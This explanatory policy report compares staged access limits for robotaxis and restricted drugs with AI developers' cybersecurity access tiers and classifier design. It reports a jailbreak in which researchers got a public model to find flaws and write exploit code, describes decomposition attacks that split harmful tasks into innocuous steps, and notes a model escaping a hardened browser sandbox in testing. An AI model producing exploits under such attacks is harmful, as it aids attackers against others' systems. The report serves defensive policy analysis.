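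On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

The August fleet cut reduced how often Cruise vehicles could meet a dangerous situation, but did not change how they responded to one. In the October collision, the software misclassified the impact and pulled the vehicle over as a safety measure. A more useful condition would have required any vehicle that hit a person to stay still until someone had checked that it was safe to move. Cruise changed the software in November through a recall of 950 vehicles.

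The DMV had another reason to suspend the whole fleet. If it had allowed 20 vehicles to continue, it would have relied on Cruise to report how they performed, just after Cruise had left out the most important fact about a crash.

NHTSA's 2025 permission for Zoox's demonstration reduced this dependence (NHTSA, 2025). It required Zoox to provide video of the whole of any crash and any police report the company received. Zoox also had to keep video of the events in its monthly reports for at least four months, send NHTSA copies of the safety reports it filed with states, and let the agency inspect the vehicles. These records come mostly from the company's own cameras, but a false account is harder to maintain when the regulator can ask for the footage.

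### Tightening in steps

The California DMV's 2026 rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or permitted weather conditions in steps, instead of having to choose between an informal request and a suspension. The agency can match the restriction to the fault. For example, it can keep vehicles that stall in floodwater off the road in heavy rain, or cut the fleet to a size the company's remote assistants can handle if vehicles block streets whenever traffic signals fail.

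A regulator whose only penalty is severe may wait too long to use it. Suspending a permit strands customers, threatens jobs and invites a legal fight, so officials may want near-certain proof first. Limiting speed for a month is much less disruptive, so they can act on weaker evidence.

A regulator may keep adding small restrictions when it should suspend the permit. It can avoid this by publishing beforehand which events lead straight to a suspension, such as a company concealing a crash or repeating a serious failure after claiming to have fixed it. For each smaller restriction, the regulator should also state what the company must show to have it lifted. Otherwise a company that has fixed the fault may remain restricted just because no one has scheduled a review.

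### Two drug programmes that ended in 2025

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. When the drug went on sale in the United States around 1990, patients could get it only with regular blood tests. Manufacturers ran separate registries until 2015, when the FDA replaced them with a single safety program, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Doctors had to submit test results, and pharmacies had to check that a patient was eligible before dispensing the drug.

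In November 2024 an FDA advisory panel voted 14–1 that the REMS programme was no longer necessary for safe use. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies or patients to take part, and formally removed the REMS in June. The REMS had lasted almost ten years, and restrictions of some kind had been in place for about 35.

The FDA decided that doctors could manage clozapine's risk of severe neutropenia without the reporting system, which had made it harder for patients to get the drug. A missed form could interrupt treatment for someone who had taken clozapine safely for years, and stopping suddenly can bring psychosis back. The label still recommends blood tests, and severe neutropenia is most common in the first months of treatment.

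The programme had also partly stopped working as a barrier. After a new version caused widespread problems in November 2021, the FDA let pharmacists dispense clozapine without the programme's authorization. The restriction formally remained for more than three years after the FDA stopped enforcing it. The FDA could have removed the pharmacy check sooner if patients could safely do without it; otherwise, it should have repaired the system.

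Critics fear that without a compulsory check, some doctors will skip tests in the early months, when they matter most. The FDA could measure this using insurance records, which show how many new patients have blood tests on schedule and how many go to hospital with severe neutropenia. The agency could compare the years before and after removal, and say in advance what increase would lead it to restore a check for new patients only.

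The other programme covered CAR-T therapies, in which doctors take a cancer patient's own immune cells, modify them to attack the cancer and put them back. The treatment can trigger cytokine release syndrome, a life-threatening immune reaction, and can also damage the nervous system. The first CAR-T therapy went on sale in August 2017. Under the REMS, only certified hospitals could give the therapies, and those hospitals had to keep the drug tocilizumab immediately available to treat the immune reaction.

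In June 2025 the FDA removed these requirements for six CAR-T therapies, almost eight years after the first approval. It said doctors now had extensive experience managing the side effects. It also cut the time patients should stay near the hospital from four weeks to two, and the time they should avoid driving from eight weeks to two. This should help patients who live far from a specialist centre. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to check for new cancers.

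However, most of this experience comes from hospitals that were certified, and their results may not predict what happens at a hospital that treats its first CAR-T patient next year. The risk is limited because manufacturers still choose which hospitals to supply, and the treatment needs specialist staff. To end such a programme carefully, a regulator could compare deaths from the immune reaction at new and experienced hospitals for the first two years.

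### A sample widening test

In these cases, regulators widened limits without saying beforehand what evidence they wanted, sometimes as competitors arrived. They also kept a restriction after they stopped enforcing it, and relied on companies to report their own failures. A written test can reduce all of these problems.

The numbers below are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them. They apply to a company that has 100 robotaxis and wants 300. The regulator reviews the record once the fleet has driven 5 million miles, which takes about a year.

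| Measure | Widen to 300 | Stay at 100 | Cut to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in 5 million miles | 0–11 | 12–26 | 27 or more |
| Failures in 60 staged emergency scenes | 0 | 1–5 | 6 or more |
| Stops of more than two minutes in a traffic lane | 0–250 | 251–500 | More than 500 |
| Unreported events in 300 randomly chosen trip videos | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |

To expand its fleet to 300 vehicles, the company must meet the widening standard on every measure. The fleet shrinks if the result on any measure falls in the last column. If the company hides a crash, the regulator suspends the permit. If a vehicle's driving causes a death, all vehicles with the same software stop until the regulator has reviewed the cause.

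The crash numbers come from the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark, which gives an average of about 19 in 5 million miles. The test counts every injury crash regardless of blame, so that the company and regulator don't have to argue about each one. It separates good fleets from bad ones fairly well:

| Fleet's true injury-crash rate | Chance of 11 or fewer crashes | Chance of 27 or more |
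|---|---|---|
| Half the human rate | 76% | Almost none |
| Same as the human rate | 4% | 4% |
| Twice the human rate | Almost none | 97% |

A fleet with Waymo's published injury rate would almost certainly have 11 or fewer injury crashes. With exactly 11, the 95 percent upper bound would be 3.64 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the larger fleet would have at most about 55 injury crashes over 15 million miles in the next year, compared with 57 for human drivers over the same distance.

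The staged scenes cover a danger that the crash count would miss. By the rule of three, 60 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5 percent. The regulator should choose the scenes and keep them secret until the day of the test, or the company may tune its software to pass them. The regulator should also choose the trip videos and compare the company's reports with police and ambulance records.

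A company could still meet a 5-million-mile requirement by driving mostly on easy roads, so the regulator could require at least a fifth of the miles at night and a minimum number in each district. A small company with 30 vehicles would need more than three years to drive 5 million miles. The regulator could let it count miles from other cities if the vehicles and software were the same, but the company should still drive perhaps 500,000 miles locally.

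The regulator would publish the results and allow three weeks for comments before raising the cap. It could lower the cap immediately, and would give the company a hearing within two weeks. If the decision were late, the cap would stay at 100, but the regulator would have to explain the delay publicly.

If the company passed, it would face the same test at 300 vehicles and again at 900, with crash numbers recalculated for the longer distances. The cap would end after a third pass, at about 65 million miles in total. The company would keep reporting for another two years, and the regulator could bring back a cap if injury crashes rose above the human rate.

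## How AI developers restrict access to their strongest models

The sample test for robotaxis depends on a regulator with the power to apply it. AI developers usually set the access tiers for their models themselves, and in most cases no law requires them to have any.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built their most detailed access tiers for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A model that finds a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone break into a system) helps the owner fix it, but also helps an attacker write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Both may type the same request, so the developer has to find out who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

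In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared misuse. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this to Anthropic's limited release of a model in 2026, since both companies publicised safety worries while holding a model back.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

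At launch, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

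According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations to the group on 2 June, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

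By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. That count is good evidence of a benefit, although the number of flaws that owners had repaired would be better. The count does not show whether anyone had misused the model.

At the start, Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable model. It did not say how well they had to work.

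### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models are identical except that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, for vetted people and organisations whose work the restrictions affect.

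Some of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might combine strict classifiers with user verification. Suppose a model receives a million security requests a week, 1,000 of them from attackers. A strict classifier stops 99 percent of the attackers' requests and 20 percent of the legitimate ones. A loose classifier stops 90 percent of the attackers' requests and 2 percent of the legitimate ones. The developer then verifies some users, who send 80 percent of the legitimate requests and 5 percent of the attackers'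 requests.

| Policy | Legitimate requests stopped | Attackers' requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for everyone | 199,800 | 10 |
| Loose filter for everyone | 19,980 | 100 |
| Loose for verified users, strict for the rest | 55,944 | about 15 |

Verification removes almost three-quarters of the false alarms and lets only about five more attack requests through. The result depends heavily on how good the checks are. If half the attackers' requests came from verified accounts, 55 would get through.

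### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw both models three days after it released them. On 12 June, it received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. US export rules allow this because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

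The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had raised concerns about jailbreaks and about the models reaching the wrong users.

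Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

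Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company said that holding every developer to such a recall standard would essentially halt new releases, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

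On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on access by foreign nationals.

The interruption also created work for companies that had built Claude into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether sales or coding tools used by staff abroad could reach the suspended models, and to record when they had cut off access.

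Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners then began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their proposal scores each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A shared scale would help a government explain its actions, but someone still has to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

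### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of verified access with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules, here as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
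| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so a freelance researcher can now apply for access to a model line that Anthropic first gave to about 50 organisations. The tiers differ in which requests the classifiers allow. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

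Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work, and applicants for the higher tiers must also provide proof of it. An in-house red team, which attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, must provide evidence of the company's security programme and the team's experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

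An established testing firm needs only one item from a list, although having one does not guarantee approval. One option is a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Such a credit shows that the firm can find flaws, but it is weak evidence that the firm will attack only systems it has permission to test.

Anthropic also tries to prevent outsiders from using an approved account. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. On its developer console, Anthropic requires organisations in the two higher tiers to turn these keys off, and from 15 December those in the Defense tier may not use them either. Other conditions depend more on trust. For example, organisations in the higher tiers attest that they run background checks on staff.

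The limits of 75 and 25 users apply to each organisation. If the roughly 200 Glasswing members all moved to Specialized Access and filled every seat, about 5,000 people could use that tier. Each administrator uses a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The limits do not restrict how many requests each person makes, so one engineer could have a model examine thousands of programs.

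Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review requests that automated checks flag. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this retention for internal work. Approval also covers only internal work, so a security firm that serves clients needs separate permission for each service. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients instruct the model directly.

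Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove members that serve customers without approval. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days, but the programme's published rules include no appeal process for a member that loses access. A testing firm could therefore lose an essential tool at short notice in the middle of a client's project.

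Approval for cyber work does not loosen the safeguards for biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology work, which Liu says it announced alongside the cyber programme for Mythos 5.1. The separation makes sense because experience breaking into computer networks does not show that someone needs a model's help with dangerous biological research.

### OpenAI's trusted access and GPT-6 Astra

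OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now offers this access as part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products.

OpenAI's restrictions went furthest with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser's protections and run commands on the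 computer.

OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to give its advanced cyber functions first to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get these functions at first. Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two trusted tiers, would get access next. OpenAI did not say what the testers had to show before it extended access to that tier.

Other users got Astra with standard safeguards. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

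On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Developers therefore need to detect repeated attempts as well as judge each request. OpenAI says it has added classifiers and now monitors high-risk users across more context to catch this kind of abuse.

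By late November the tiers worked as follows for some of the main models, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
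| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Almost three months after OpenAI promised to extend Astra's cyber functions through Blue, Blue approval alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals. Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, however, has widened over time. In June only a small group of partners could use it, and by November individuals with Blue approval could use it with fewer refusals. Widening access is reasonable if attackers can by then get similar help from other models, but OpenAI has not published this or any other test for when it will do so.

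Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only businesses can apply for Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that identity checks for individuals include government ID. Individuals must also secure their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, a login method that is much harder to steal than a password. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Those who did not would return to standard access but keep their accounts.

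OpenAI may require organisations to describe their cybersecurity skills and the work they want to do. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It offers GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations it has approved for that model and whose required security setup it has verified. API requests must come from approved internet addresses.

Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not use Daybreak in products for customers. They also have to turn on the reduced refusals, which limits accidental use. Approval does not include zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the extra checks are not expected to prevent all misuse, so some safeguards remain even in the Red tier.

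### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Partners can use the model with CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes repairs. The program gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms. Flynn (2026) reports more than 650 participating partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

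Organisations apply for access through Google's cloud sales staff. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical behaviour. Partners may use the model only for defence and academic research, including authorised simulated attacks. Only their internal cybersecurity, incident-response or testing teams may use it, and partners may not share or resell access.

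Google makes each partner track which employees use the model and what they do with it. This spreads the monitoring across 650 organisations, but an employer may be slow to report its own staff. Google says it will expand access as users' needs change, but it gives no target and doesn't say what evidence it will consider.

### Companies that choose the defenders

These programmes let AI companies influence who can best defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in an industry that used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A partner that can find flaws months before a rival may gain customers because of its early access rather than its skill.

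Developers also earn money from this access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That gives OpenAI a reason to approve large customers, although it says buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak. It could make that claim easier to check by publishing approval rates for large customers, small firms and individuals.

Large organisations also find the paperwork easier. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Individuals can apply for the lower tiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps small defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits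 for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software.

Glasswing's announcement suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who gets access, which would remove the developer's commercial interest from the decision. It would need staff who can judge a testing firm's credentials within days.

### Voluntary limits and government orders

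The tiers are voluntary. Users accept terms when they join and can lose access if they break them, but the developer can usually rewrite the terms or drop a tier when it chooses.

The US government has nevertheless become involved in some of these decisions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

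The order also called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

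Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The clause did not prevent this because it limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. The controls were binding, and Anthropic obeyed them although it disagreed.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 later that month is harder to classify. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer, and describes the release as the first by a US developer under a government-managed list. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. The request may not have been legally binding, but two weeks after the Fable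 5 order, OpenAI had good reason to agree.

Anthropic has since promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for tests. It also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government. Officials' views may therefore affect whether an organisation gets access to test a power grid, but the programme's rules do not cover how Anthropic settles disagreements with the government.

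Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a law would probably give officials more power over developers than the June executive order does. It could also require officials to state their evidence, which Anthropic says the letter of 12 June did not do in any detail.

### The three cyber programmes compared

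| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Adults and organisations for Blue, organisations for Red | Governments, critical infrastructure, technology platforms and other trusted partners |
| Identity and purpose checks | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, and proof of it for higher tiers | Government ID for individuals, review of skills and intended use for organisations | Background check on the organisation |
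| What stays prohibited | Destructive attacks, extortion, election interference and unapproved customer services | Unauthorised testing and use in customer products | Anything except defence and academic research, and any resale |
| Records | Anthropic keeps data, with some exemptions | Approval does not include zero data retention | Partners track employees' access and use |
| How users lose access | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it for policy violations | Individuals without the required account security return to standard access | No published procedure |
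| Number of users | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June 2026 | Not published | More than 650 partners |
| Evidence needed to widen access | No published test | No published test | No published test |
| Legal standing | Voluntary, with US government involvement in top-tier reviews | Voluntary, though the government asked for a limited GPT-5.6 preview | Voluntary |

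## Designing an AI access limit from the vehicle, drone and drug examples

None of the three cyber programmes has published what evidence it would need before widening access. A developer or regulator writing that requirement can borrow most of it from the rules for vehicles, drones and drugs, but some of those rules fit AI models better than others.

| Older tool | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
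|---|---|---|
| Cap on vehicles or drones | Cap on users, requests, computing power or agents | Well, if the unit tracks the work the model does |
| Operating area | Permitted tasks, tools and networks | Well for networks and tools, less well for tasks |
| Certified prescribers | Verified users | Fairly well, though a verified user can still misuse the model |
| Crash and mileage reports | Logs of requests | The developer sees every request but rarely the harm that follows |
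| Grounding a fleet | Switching off a hosted model, which users reach over the internet | Very well, unless someone has copied the model |

### What to count

A cap on users is the easiest to enforce, but it does little to limit how much work the model does. Suppose a developer limits a tier to 1,000 users, and each user runs one AI agent, a model that carries out a long task with software tools and without instructions at every step. If each agent works 40 hours a week, the tier uses 40,000 agent-hours a week. If each user instead runs 50 agents day and night, the tier uses 8.4 million, or 210 times as many.

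The number of users still matters because each new user might be an attacker. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that wider access reaches more malicious actors and affects the ability to intervene.

A single request might ask for a line of code or start a week of work, so requests vary far more than vehicle miles, even though they look like a closer match. Computing power measures the work more evenly, but a fixed amount of computing does more each year because developers keep making models more efficient.

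*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a limit of this kind for training. Cloud companies would verify customers, log their use, and refuse unverified customers the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Such a limit suits training better than everyday use, because training takes an enormous amount of computing, while a single successful attack using a model may take very little.

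A cap on the number of agents running at once limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. If the developer takes 30 minutes to detect a stolen account, an attacker can get 2.5 agent-hours of work from five agents, or 250 agent-hours from 500 agents. For a model that acts on computer systems, a developer could cap both the number of agents running at once and the total agent-hours. If the danger is a single answer, such as a missing step in making a weapon, the amount of use is a poor measure of the harm, and the developer has to limit what the model may answer and for whom.

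### The edge of an AI operating area

The operational design domain, or ODD, has an AI counterpart. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model for every possible use. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic aircraft.

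Khlaaf would describe an AI system's operating conditions under five headings: the field of use, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect, and assets such as data and computing power. An assessor works through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. For a cybersecurity tier, the resulting operating area might include these entries:

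| Element | Example entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Only systems on an approved list | Block every other connection |
| Tools | A code scanner and a test computer, but no email | Give the agent no other tools |
| Tasks | Finding and confirming flaws, but no self-spreading code | A classifier reads requests and answers |
| Purpose | Repairing the customer's own systems | Evidence from outside the conversation |

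A network list works like a geofence, because software can check each connection against it. Limits on tasks are more like the ban on driving in heavy smoke, since the system has to detect the condition before it can follow the rule. People also disagree about which tasks a limit covers. A short program that proves a flaw exists may be a normal part of a repair, but a few changes can turn it into a weapon.

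Anthropic tested how its own tiers affect this boundary. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50 | 0 |
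| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The classifiers blocked every attempt at the first prompt when an organisation had no approval. Under Red Team Access, the model completed 68 percent of the attempts, close to the 67.6 percent that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. The classifiers therefore offered no measurable protection on these tasks once an organisation had Red Team approval, so safety depended on vetting and monitoring. They still block some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware.

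The four successes under Defense Access matter because individuals can join that tier. All four could come from a single challenge, so they don't give a reliable success rate. The benchmark also doesn't show how well the blocks work against someone who disguises a request, because it measures skill at attacks.

One such disguise is to split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls these decomposition attacks. A classifier that judges each request separately can approve every step of a harmful plan, so a developer should also review whole sessions. Where possible, the developer should put the strictest limits on networks and tools, because enforcing those limits does not require software to interpret anyone's intentions.

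### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a week, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier detects 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest:

harmful requests flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. If staff need five minutes to review each flag, the developer needs about 104 full-time reviewers to find 99 harmful requests. If the developer automatically refuses every flagged request, it turns away 50,000 harmless requests a week. The false-alarm rate in this example is realistic. Wybitul cites an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of queries.

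For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent. A second, independent classifier of the same quality would leave 250 false flags and 98 correct ones, but two classifiers trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes.

Better classifiers cannot solve the whole problem because an attacker and an honest user may send the same request, in biology as in cybersecurity. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Users can also make up a harmless explanation for their work.

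Wybitul proposes giving the classifier an easier question. It only decides what kind of content is involved, and the system then checks whether the user has permission for that kind. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests ask for exploits, including all 100 harmful ones. Vetted users send 90,000 of these, of which 5 are harmful. The developer refuses exploit requests from everyone else and checks those from vetted users for misuse. If every check has the same error rates as before, the results change like this:

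| | Check every request for harm | Allow exploits only for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 99 |
| Flags for staff to review | About 50,100 | About 455 |
| Share of reviewed flags that are harmful | 1 in 506 | 1 in 92 |
| Harmless requests refused automatically | None | About 59,300 |

Vetting cuts the reviewers' work by 99 percent. It also lets them see who sent a flagged request and which systems that person may test. Unvetted users, however, have more harmless requests refused. They can apply for approval, but that does not help those who cannot qualify.

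The misuse check may work less well on vetted users than on everyone else, because an attacker who has passed vetting will probably send requests that look like ordinary professional work. The table is based on the assumption that the check works equally well on both groups.

### From certified prescribers to verified users

Banks must check a customer's identity before opening an account, to make money laundering harder. Several proposals would apply these know-your-customer rules to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says a developer should separately check whether it wants to support the intended use and whether the user is trustworthy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of virologists, who could get help with pathogen research after verification. It adds that verification makes bans more effective, since a banned user has to get past the identity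 check again to regain access.

Wybitul would require identity checks for moderate risks and professional certificates for high ones. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, or 85,000 of the 10 million in the example. But verification would link people's real names to their questions, so a leak could expose sensitive research.

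A customer's identity is weak evidence of what they intend to do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers a similar check on companies that use advanced computing, in which a provider would compare the customer's stated use with official records of its business. The paper acknowledges that a shell company could hide a harmful purpose, and treats the check as one layer of enforcement rather than the main safeguard against determined adversaries.

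The fentanyl programme had a related weakness, because it certified doctors but did not require proof that each patient was suitable. For a cyber tier, the equivalent of a patient's test result is proof that the user is authorised to attack a particular system. The developer could give the customer a code to place on that system, much as website owners prove control of a domain, and the agent would not start until the code was in place. This would not catch a dishonest employee who controls the system, but it would stop an approved user from attacking a stranger's network just by claiming permission.

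Some drugs are so risky that patients receive them only in a hospital. Anthropic's rules for managed services follow a similar idea. Under these rules, a security firm's staff use Claude on a client's behalf, and the client does not instruct the model and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A small hospital could benefit from a powerful model this way without having to secure its own access.

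### Structured and differential access

The general idea behind these tiers is older than the current programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the software. The developer would restrict how people use the model and prevent them from removing those restrictions. Shevlane favoured cloud services because a program on a user's own computer is much easier to modify.

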